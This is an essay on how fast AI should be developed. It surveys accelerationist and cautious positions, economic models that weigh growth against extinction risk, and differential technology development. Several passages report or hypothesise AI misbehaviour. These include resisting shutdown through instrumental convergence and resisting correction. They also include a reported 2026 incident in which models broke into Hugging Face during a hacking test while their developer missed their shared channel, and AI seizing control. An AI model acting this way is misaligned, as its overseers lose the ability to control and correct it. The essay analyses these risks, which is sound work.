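# Reconciling rapid technological progress with limits on catastrophic risk from AI

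## The conflict between speed and safety, and the main positions on it

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how fast advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should develop. Faster progress would bring medicines, wealth and better defences sooner, and each year of delay means some people die of causes that the technology would have prevented. But it may also give small groups the means to kill huge numbers of people, or produce systems that their makers cannot control, and some of that damage would be irreversible. Similar arguments arose over nuclear power and genetic engineering. The argument over AI is harder to settle because the companies promising cures are building them on the same models that worry critics, and rules that slow the danger will usually slow some of the benefits too.

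Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the collapse of vital systems, such as the power grid or the food supply. Existential risk, its most extreme form, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter, so its maker cannot recall it. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

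### The case for speed

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, saying that AI could prevent deaths from common causes such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He calls it "a form of murder" when people die because someone held back the AI that would have saved them. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value and the rest goes to everyone else. If AI follows that pattern, a slowdown that costs AI companies one dollar would cost the public nearly fifty.

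Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023) partly as a reply to the manifesto. He accepts much of Andreessen's argument but disagrees with him about AI. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the past century. Both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward are visible on it, but the gains from better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure are far larger, in poor countries as well as rich ones. Given that record, slowing the whole process by a decade to avoid its harms would very probably have caused more deaths than it prevented. Buterin thinks drug regulators and bioethicists routinely make this mistake by giving more weight to twenty deaths in a failed trial than to 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment. He is wary of slowing even a single sector, because the sectors depend on one another.

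Pessimists have also repeatedly been wrong, as with their predictions since 1798 of ruin from overpopulation. Buterin traces harms such as China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India to the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s, which held that population and industry would exhaust the Earth's resources. He thinks opponents of the printing press, the telephone and contraception were wrong too.

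All this is good evidence about technology as a whole but weaker evidence about any one technology because, as Buterin himself points out, people noticed serious damage, such as London's smog or the hole in the ozone layer, and deliberately fixed it, often with the next generation of technology. He sums up the pattern as version N of a civilisation's technology causing a problem that version N+1 solves. That works only if enough people and institutions survive version N to build the next one. Londoners breathed filthy air for the better part of a century before it cleared, and the city survived the delay. The case for restraint rests on the claim that people may not have that long to correct a serious mistake with advanced AI.

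### The case for restraint

Some of the danger comes from people who would misuse AI. Buterin pointed out in 2023 that a customer could already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory for synthesis and have the result within five days. He added that an engineered plague, unlike a nuclear missile, does not reveal who sent it. An AI model that supplied the missing expertise would let more people attempt such an attack. It would also let more people attack computer networks, where the model can do much of the work itself.

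The other danger comes from the systems themselves. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a very capable AI might compete with people for resources, or resist being switched off, without being hostile to them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Developers could try to give the system a goal that rules out such behaviour, but nobody yet knows how to write one that still does so in situations they did not foresee.

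This was only theory until July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, during a test of the models' hacking skills. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and found out only after the attack. The episode shows that a leading developer failed to see what its own systems were doing, though it falls well short of showing that an AI would try to disempower humanity.

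These dangers bear on the argument about speed because there may be no second attempt. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defines a "point of no return" as the moment after which an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would face no plausible resistance. He estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to do so, given companies' current safety efforts, and a 50% chance if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage. If that disaster does not happen, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a war on the way there. He gives a 50% chance that a frightening AI accident, on the scale of the September 11 attacks or the arrival of Covid, will come early enough to serve as a warning.

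Nobody has a method for measuring such probabilities. These are one man's guesses, and other people's differ widely. According to Buterin, machine-learning researchers who answered a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 to 10% on average. Drake Thomas, who works at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at around 40%, though he calls this number very approximate.

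Still, even the low figures matter, as a rough calculation shows. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and about 60 million people die each year from all causes. Counting only people now alive, a delay that removed the whole 5% risk would save more expected lives than six years of a technology that prevented every death on Earth. A delay that removed only a tenth of the risk would save as many as about eight months of that technology. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on how much it would reduce the risk. Alexander thinks the reduction could be large. He estimates that the chance of doom would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good safety team that had ample compute and years to work than with a mediocre team rushed by its company.

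Restricting AI carries its own danger, because whoever enforces the restrictions would gain power. In nine social media polls, Buterin asked his followers whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolised by a single body with a ten-year head start. He varied the monopolist across companies, governments and international organisations. A majority preferred the delay in every poll, and by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small and the respondents were self-selected, but the result fits a worry shared by accelerationists and safety advocates that rules against dangerous AI could leave a handful of people in permanent control of it.

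### Who holds which position

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is at one end of the debate and holds that technological progress should go as fast as possible. Pseudonymous writers developed it online in 2022, among them Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Most of its adherents consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible, and expect competition among many AIs in a market to contain any risk better than a regulator could. Andreessen's manifesto is the best-known statement of a similar outlook. He counts "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. He also blames the failure to build nuclear power on the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until someone shows it to be safe.

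But the manifesto contains no estimate of AI's dangers and no argument that the historical pattern should hold for machines more capable than people. Buterin doubts that competition would keep such machines in balance. The share of Ethereum's network running its most-used software fell from above 70% to under 45%, he reports, only because people worked deliberately to reduce it, and a self-improving AI could pull ahead much faster than a piece of software gains users.

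Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both camps overestimate how abruptly AI will change things. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will be transformative, as electricity and the internet were, but over decades. New methods have to become products, and then organisations have to rebuild their work around them. Factory owners had electric dynamos for nearly forty years before the gains showed up in productivity figures, because they first had to redesign the factories. Adoption is even slower where errors could cause serious harm, and for good reason. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of the cases once hospitals used it.

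The two therefore favour a policy of resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and are sceptical of limits on AI itself. In a 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. In their view, rules meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would have to grow steadily more intrusive, and one technical breakthrough could still defeat them. They would accept milder steps, such as tests before release that give defenders time to prepare.

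Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. That part of their case depends on governments investing in defences, which they admit the American government has done poorly. Alexander challenges their timing as well. His median guess is that once AI can do most office work, it will take ten years to actually do half of it, but only four to outclass the best human experts. If he is right, superhuman systems will arrive while society is still absorbing ordinary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome and attach no probabilities to the others, so their argument largely fails to account for the unlikely disasters that worry Alexander.

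Several positions lie between acceleration and a halt. Buterin proposes d/acc, a programme of defensive, decentralised and differential acceleration. He wants to keep building quickly, but to favour protective technologies, such as rapid vaccines and secure software, over those that help an attacker.

Others would let most uses of AI advance quickly and limit the pace only of the most capable systems. In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies and outside analysts signed an open letter asking for the ability to slow development of those systems if necessary. One signatory, the policy analyst Dean Ball, envisions a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today. Mowshowitz observes that most signatories want better chatbots, doctors and science at least as quickly as the letter's opponents do, but want to avoid the runaway stage they expect to follow.

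A more modest hope is that rivals who reject general limits might still agree to prevent particular disasters that would hurt them all. Alexander notes that Chinese leaders have spoken officially about AI's risks, more often unemployment but sometimes existential danger.

The most cautious camp wants frontier development to stop until someone can show that it is safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wants an international halt and has drafted a treaty for one. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute organised, calls for a ban on developing AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that such AI can be developed safely and strong public support for it.

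After the Hugging Face attack, US Senator Bernie Sanders took up the demand for a pause. He wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, calling on them to pause and reminding them that they had promised to stop if safeguards fell behind. OpenAI locked down its newest model, Astra, but according to Mowshowitz it had no interest in an extended pause.

### How fast AI is moving in late 2026

Mowshowitz thinks that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how much progress people expect. As of October 2026, the most widely used measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and at least 16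 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measurements beyond 16 hours. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days; later estimates by others are nearer four months. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The wider economy has changed far less. In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor could still point to average growth and American unemployment below 5%.

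Both sides can cite these figures, because they don't settle what would happen if AI systems took over the research entirely. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects that improvements that now take three to six months would then arrive at least once a day. Alexander considers recursive self-improvement one of the largest gaps in his understanding. He thinks it might fizzle out for lack of compute, or it might "go vertical".

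Hammond also writes that the companies closest to full automation say they are unprepared for it, yet each feels caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. He thinks the danger is now great enough that a company should stop for its own sake, and that one company stopping would make it easier for the next. The prospects look worse between states. Alexander estimates a 15% chance that talks between the United States and China would produce a well-designed pause, even if Washington wanted one today. Every middle position requires somebody to give up some speed, or at least to spend on protection what a rival may spend on getting ahead. It is unclear whether any of these positions can last, since whoever holds back may be overtaken.

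## What economic models say about growth, speed and risk

Economists have tried to work out how much restraint would be worthwhile if someone could choose it. They mostly ignore competition between rivals and ask how much danger a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. They also ask whether faster growth increases the total danger, since a slower society spends longer exposed to the dangerous technology it already has.

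### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) models a society that chooses only how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, reaching e^(gT) times its starting level. The AI also carries a hazard rate δ, the chance per year that it kills everyone given that it has not yet done so, and the chance of surviving all T years is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once. Survivors then enjoy the higher consumption permanently.

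In Jones's model, one more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g and kills everyone with probability δ. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life, v, in years of consumption. The extra year is worth it as long as δ × v is smaller than g, so society should stop using AI when v reaches g/δ. v rises to that level because another dollar matters less to people as they get richer. Population size doesn't affect the result, because the same people enjoy the growth and run the risk.

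Jones estimates that v, the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, is about 6 for the United States today. Typical estimates value the life of a 40-year-old American at around $10 million. Spread over perhaps 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, compared with average consumption of about $40,000.

Jones then supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, at a hazard rate of 1%. Society should therefore carry on until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If utility, the economist's measure of well-being, follows the logarithm of consumption, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Then v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. This takes 40 years, and humanity has a one in three chance of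 dying out in that time.

At a hazard rate of 2%, however, g/δ is only 5. The value of life already exceeds that, so society should never switch the AI on. Raising the hazard rate by one percentage point thus changes the model's recommendation from accepting a one-in-three risk of human extinction to never using the AI. Expert estimates of the risk differ by much more than that, and Jones admits that both hazard rates are "completely made up".

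The answer changes just as sharply with the curvature of utility, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. This coefficient equals 1 for logarithmic utility and is higher when extra consumption loses its value faster. With γ at 2 and the hazard rate back at 1%, society should run the AI for only 4.5 years, raising consumption by 57% and accepting about a 4% risk of extinction. With γ at 3, it should run the AI for 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%.

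Curvature matters this much because utility has an upper limit when γ exceeds 1. If consumption, c, is measured relative to today's level and γ is 2, Jones's figures make utility 7 − 1/c. Utility is then 6 today, 6.5 at twice today's consumption and 6.9 at ten times, and it never reaches 7. Unlimited wealth would add only a sixth to the value of being alive, so someone with these preferences should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to get it. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so enough growth can make up for almost any risk.

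By the same arithmetic, a society would lose little by holding back. With γ at 2, the best possible use of AI raises expected utility by just over 1% compared with never using it. Even under logarithmic utility, using AI for 40 years raises expected utility only from 6 to about 6.7, because the one-in-three chance of extinction offsets most of the gain.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, try values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, in line with most empirical estimates. They also warn that economists use γ to describe how people spread consumption over time, and that nobody knows whether it describes humanity's willingness to risk extinction. Jones also prefers values above 1, because at 1 or below, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain annihilation, which he finds unappealing.

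Jones treats AI as a danger that strikes at once or not at all. Growiec and Prettner also allow for an AI that serves people well for years and turns deadly later, perhaps because its side effects build up and it resists correction. They calculate the chance of doom from four probabilities: that AI capable of all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over the key decisions, that its goals conflict with human welfare, and, if they do not conflict at first, that nobody can correct it later. Setting each probability to one half gives a 19% chance of doom, though they offer such numbers only as illustrations. They conclude that a planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. If the planner could not eliminate it, doing without such AI might be even better. That last result fails only if the utility function has no upper limit, and even then the planner would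 pay heavily for safety.

Growiec and Prettner's framework also applies to the middle positions. For growth to approach 20 to 30% a year, the historical pace of improvement in computer hardware, machines would have to take over high-level decisions too, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit growth. If people stay in charge, AI still raises growth, but growth does not explode and, by assumption, AI poses no risk of extinction. With γ above 1, the growth such a society gives up is worth little to it. The assumption of no extinction risk is generous, since the framework leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

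*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that Jones has since turned to how much to spend on reducing the risk. The values in Jones's earlier paper already imply large sums. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, or two and a half years of average consumption, and removing a 0.1% chance is worth $10,000. These sums are only upper limits on what is worth spending, and they don't show whether the spending would reduce the risk.

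People will also disagree about the gamble for reasons other than the odds. In Jones's model, the poor should accept more risk than the rich, because extra consumption benefits them more. Growiec and Prettner point out that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Competition may also make some of them feel forced to gamble. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should rationally take bigger risks than is good for humanity. Better safety techniques might then tempt them to deploy sooner, so the risk to everyone might not fall.

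### When AI also lengthens lives

In the first model, AI's only benefit is to make people richer. Andreessen's case for speed rests largely on lives saved, a benefit that the ceiling on utility does not limit. In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI, and asks how large that risk could be before adoption stops being worthwhile. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or halves.

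| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

*The largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting, from Jones's second model.*

When γ is 2 or 3, going from fast growth to infinite wealth barely changes the acceptable risk, because ordinary growth would carry people towards the ceiling on utility anyway and AI only gets them there sooner. Lower mortality has a much larger effect because deaths prevented and deaths risked are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". When γ is 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from about 5% to 29%, and would justify a risk of about 25% even without any extra growth.

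Giving more weight to future generations does not always mean accepting less risk. If AI brings no medical gains, a society that discounts the future less should accept less risk, and in the limit none. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation also lives longer. That figure comes from a case in which the value of the future grows almost without limit with AI but not without it. Jones also gives a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, in which a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan.

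Many people would reject both figures, and Jones understands why. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Most people feel extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner think evolution may explain this feeling, since births can make up for individual deaths but not for the death of everyone.

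The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the argument from longer life much further. Bostrom likens launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. He counts only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching at once would therefore raise their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%.

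Bostrom's 97% threshold is for average life expectancy, and it would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives. He also considers people who value later years less. If they discount each future year by 3%, the same formula gives a threshold of about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing.

Society could also delay a launch instead of choosing between now and never, so Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the extra safety outweighs the deaths that occur in the meantime. His assumption of 40 remaining years means that a constant 2.5% of people die each year. If the risk of a failed launch is 20%, waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by about two percentage points. The best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, because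 very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless.

That constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which over a year is less than 0.8% of the world's population. The average person has 40 years left, but few people die in any given year, because most deaths occur in old age. At the real death rate, a year's delay would be justified if it cut the risk by about 0.6 percentage points.

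Bostrom prefers to put most of the delay after the system is built, because he argues that safety researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to test. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Repeated test failures would lengthen the pause and repeated passes would shorten it, provided that whoever controlled the system was willing to act on the results. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

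Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits Bostrom's advice for the years before such a system exists better than his advice for launching it. But Bostrom does leave out the loss of all future generations, which matters most to many advocates of restraint. In a note published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse that loss as well but might never do so.

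Bostrom's case for haste also depends on superintelligence being the only way to get treatments for ageing. He grants that narrower AI, or medical research without AI, might produce them first. If people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, a 50-year wait for a safer superintelligence would lead to no more deaths than a wait of under ten years does now. Using existing AI to speed up medicine would then strengthen the case for developing superintelligence cautiously.

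### Whether going faster adds to the danger

Jones and Bostrom both weigh the benefits of speed against its dangers. Speed might also reduce the danger, depending on its source. State risk lasts as long as a society remains at a given level of technology. A world with nuclear arsenals, for example, faces this risk every year. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology and doesn't depend on how long the society then stays there.

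*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with state risk alone, where each level of technology has its own hazard rate. Total risk is the sum of each level's hazard rate multiplied by the time spent at that level. A society that moves twice as fast spends half as long at every level, so it runs half the total risk. In this model, people who see the yearly hazard climb faster during the acceleration would be wrong to think it reckless, because they are also getting through the dangerous levels sooner.

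Stopping for good would be worse than either speed, because a society that stays where it is keeps its present hazard rate, and any constant hazard eventually brings a catastrophe. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, though, the world would have an even chance of lasting almost 700 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs again.

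None of this helps unless the hazard rate eventually falls, and historically technology seems to have raised it. To explain why it might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, for instance by banning a dangerous production method or paying for early detection of pandemics. In their model, new technology always raises the hazard rate if the planner does nothing. While society is poor, the planner does nothing, because consumption is worth a lot to it and its future is worth comparatively little. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to give up consumption and the hazard rate falls. The hazard rate therefore follows an inverted U, like the one some economists find for pollution, which rises as a country industrialises and declines once its people are rich enough to want clean air.

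In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1, the same condition that makes Jones's society cautious about AI. Here, that condition lets society spend enough on safety to reduce the risk. Faster growth gets society past the peak of the inverted U sooner, after which risk falls. The prospect of a richer future also gives the planner a reason to be more careful now.

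Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case in which the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is then roughly 65%. If technology jumped ten years ahead today, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. These figures are not a forecast, because they chose several of the inputs to make the curve easy to see.

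That gain is small for a ten-year leap. If the leap carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, it would do more harm than good. Even the lower estimates of extinction risk from AI cited earlier, 5 to 10%, are several times that. So escaping today's state risk cannot justify a fast transition to advanced AI unless speed adds very little to the danger.

In the simulation, technology grows by 2% a year in the long run but consumption grows by only 0.8%, because the planner devotes an ever larger share of what society could consume to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed therefore relies on strict regulation later. They say their paper does not support the view that society should never give up much consumption for safety, which is one reading of Andreessen's position.

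In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy describes earlier models by Jones and by Aschenbrenner in which inventors can work on either ordinary or safety technology. In these models, societies put safety ahead of growth as they get richer, and Clancy thinks the data support this. He therefore takes seriously the view that safety now deserves more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. But he also acknowledges that Aschenbrenner's model can favour faster growth. Growth raises the yearly danger for a while, but a society that gets rich sooner may face fewer dangerous years before it spends heavily on safety.

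Transition risk, by contrast, can be modelled by treating technological progress as a series of experiments, each with some chance of ending in disaster. Jones assumes that the danger of each experiment doesn't depend on when it happens. Under that assumption, going faster brings the same experiments forward without changing the total risk, and only stopping before the most dangerous ones would reduce it.

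Faster progress raises the total hazard when running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this with an exponent, ζ, on the speed of progress. At ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, so the total doubles. The hazard from AI might well be convex, meaning that it rises more than in proportion to speed, because a company that trains its next system before it understands the last one cannot apply what it would have learned.

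Good policy can offset some of this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once the planner is spending on safety, a brief acceleration can lower total transition risk even with a convex hazard, because the planner responds to the higher danger by spending more. This works best when one safety measure covers many experiments at once. For example, monitoring a city's sewage for new pathogens covers every laboratory there, however many experiments are under way, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. The two economists concede that their formula exaggerates the shared kind of protection.

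Trammell and Aschenbrenner have also become more guarded about their overall conclusion. In 2024 they wrote that concern for long-term survival should typically favour speeding up technology. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they claim instead that risk is lowest at a growth rate that is typically above zero and "may easily be high". They explain, in a passage from the newer text quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that with a convex hazard, faster growth raises transition risk as it lowers state risk. The safest speed can therefore be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

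A simplified formula shows the tradeoff between the two risks. Let k be the speed of progress, with 1 as the present speed, and let S and X be the total state and transition hazards at the present speed. At speed k, the total state hazard is S/k, which falls as progress speeds up. If the transition hazard is convex with ζ = 2, its total is Xk, which rises. The sum S/k + Xk is lowest at k = √(S/X), where the two parts are equal. A total hazard of H corresponds to a 1 − e^(−H) chance of catastrophe.

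| S | X | Speed (k) | State hazard | Transition hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 11.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 9.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 11.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 18.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 1/3 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 11.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 1/9 | 0.180 | 0.020 | 18.1% |

*Invented values for S and X, to show how the safest speed depends on them.*

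In one case, most of the danger comes from the present state of the world, and doubling the speed is safest. In a second case, most of it comes from the transition, and the safest speed is a third of the present one. Slowing to a ninth of the present speed in that case is as dangerous as not slowing at all. If the transition is harmless, as most effective accelerationists think, it is safest to go as fast as possible. But nobody has measured the risk from the present state (S) or from the transition (X) for AI. The formula also assumes that society moves at a constant speed throughout and that people learn nothing from having more time.

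### How far the results apply to AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's favourable results apply to speeding up all technologies equally, vaccines as much as pathogens. They accept that changing the order in which technologies arrive may reduce risk more than any change in overall speed. They also show that uneven acceleration can make catastrophe certain. In one example, the hazard is proportional to dangerous technology, and protective institutions divide it by the square of the time elapsed, however fast technology advances. Catastrophe is then certain if dangerous technology grows slightly faster than in proportion to time, but if it grows slightly more slowly, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive.

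That example is closer to the present state of AI than a uniform acceleration is. AI may greatly speed up software and laboratory research, but legislatures and safety inspectors are unlikely to speed up as much, and treaties still take years to negotiate.

The planner is also a simplifying assumption. In a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that a country afraid of conquest will build dangerous weapons however rich it becomes. Greater wealth would then pay for more of them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

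It is also unclear how much of AI's danger is state risk and how much is transition risk. An open-weight model that helped people make pathogens would be a state risk, because nobody could recall it and the danger would last until defences caught up. Faster work on defences would shorten that period. A new system that might seize control as soon as it could would be mostly a transition risk, and escaping today's dangers quickly would not make it safer.

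How much risk a delay adds also depends on the size of the state risk. At the 0.1% a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, ten years of delay would add about one percentage point to the chance of an existential catastrophe. Scott Alexander thinks a very good safety team with years to work would lower the chance of doom by 20 points compared with a mediocre, rushed one. If the delay achieved even a tenth of that, it would remove more risk than it added. But the state risk might not stay at 0.1%. Bostrom considers it possible that the world will become more dangerous around the time superintelligence is within reach, for instance if weaker systems spread the means to make bioweapons or push rival powers towards war. He makes no firm forecast, but thinks a dramatic change in death rates at that point would more likely be a rise than a fall. At 1% a year, a ten-year delay would add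 nearly ten points, so a short delay is much easier to defend than a long one.

How people use a delay matters at least as much as how long it lasts. Gan assumes that a deployed AI model is a hazard for every month it is in use, and that each advance in capability adds a further hazard that depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. Under these assumptions, slowing down alone increases the total risk, because it adds months of exposure without making the advances less dangerous. Delay helps only if researchers use it to learn how to make later systems safer.

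Gan quantifies this using judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one worked example, the chance of losing control of AI is 75% if development runs at full speed for the final 18 months. Under one of Gan's policies, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule up to a year late. Its computing power has grown by then, so it can keep to the schedule with a smaller share and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from the company's services over five years.

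By Jones's standards that would be well worth it, but it depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan's main scenario assumes that a company using all its computing power for safety could halve the hazard in 2.9 months. If safety research is actually less than 57% as productive as that, no policy could keep the monthly risk near 1% without delaying development by more than a year.

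## Developing protective technology first

A dangerous technology does the most harm when it spreads before anyone can protect against it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that changing the order in which technologies arrive may matter more than changing the overall pace. Differential technology development means trying to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones so that protection arrives first.

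### Why the order of arrival matters

Bostrom gave the idea its name in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought nobody could permanently prevent a technology of great commercial value, at least in a world of many independent states, but people might still influence which technologies came first. One of his examples was molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical building of machines atom by atom. He wanted defences against it in place before many powers could use it to attack.

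The order in which dangerous and protective technologies arrive can greatly affect the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the means to make a dangerous pathogen become widely available in four years and a good defence in ten. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% in each of the six years between, the total risk over that period is about 6%.

| Change | Threat arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
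|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 4 | Year 10 | 6 | 5.9% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Only the threat twice as fast | Year 2 | Year 10 | 8 | 7.7% |
| Threat delayed by a year | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Only the defence twice as fast | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Defence twice as fast, threat delayed by a year | Year 5 | Year 5 | 0 | 0% |

*Invented dates and hazard rate, assuming that the defence works completely once it arrives.*

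Doubling the speed of all development halves the period of exposure between the arrival of a threat and the arrival of a defence, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk. Doubling the speed of the threat alone lengthens that period, and AI could have that effect if attackers adopt it sooner than hospitals and software maintainers do. Delaying the threat by a year does little on its own, but it closes the gap if the defence is also developed twice as fast. Without a faster defence, closing the gap would take a six-year delay.

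Twenty years after Bostrom's paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself. For example, a coded lock on a nuclear warhead prevents unauthorised people from arming it. A defensive technology leaves the danger as it is but limits the damage, as a vaccine does by protecting the people a virus might infect. A substitute provides a similar benefit with less danger, such as solar panels in place of coal.

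Solar power is also the best evidence that people can change when a technology arrives. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin credits its progress to decades of concern about the climate, which motivated engineers to work on it and governments and companies to pay for the research. He doubts that people would have chosen it for profit alone.

All three kinds of protection have counterparts in AI. Methods for controlling a model's behaviour are safety technologies, and repairing software before a model can attack it is a defence. A narrow AI that designs drugs but cannot act on its own might substitute for a more general system. A funder who wants to favour any of these has to predict what a technology will do and be able to speed up or delay its arrival.

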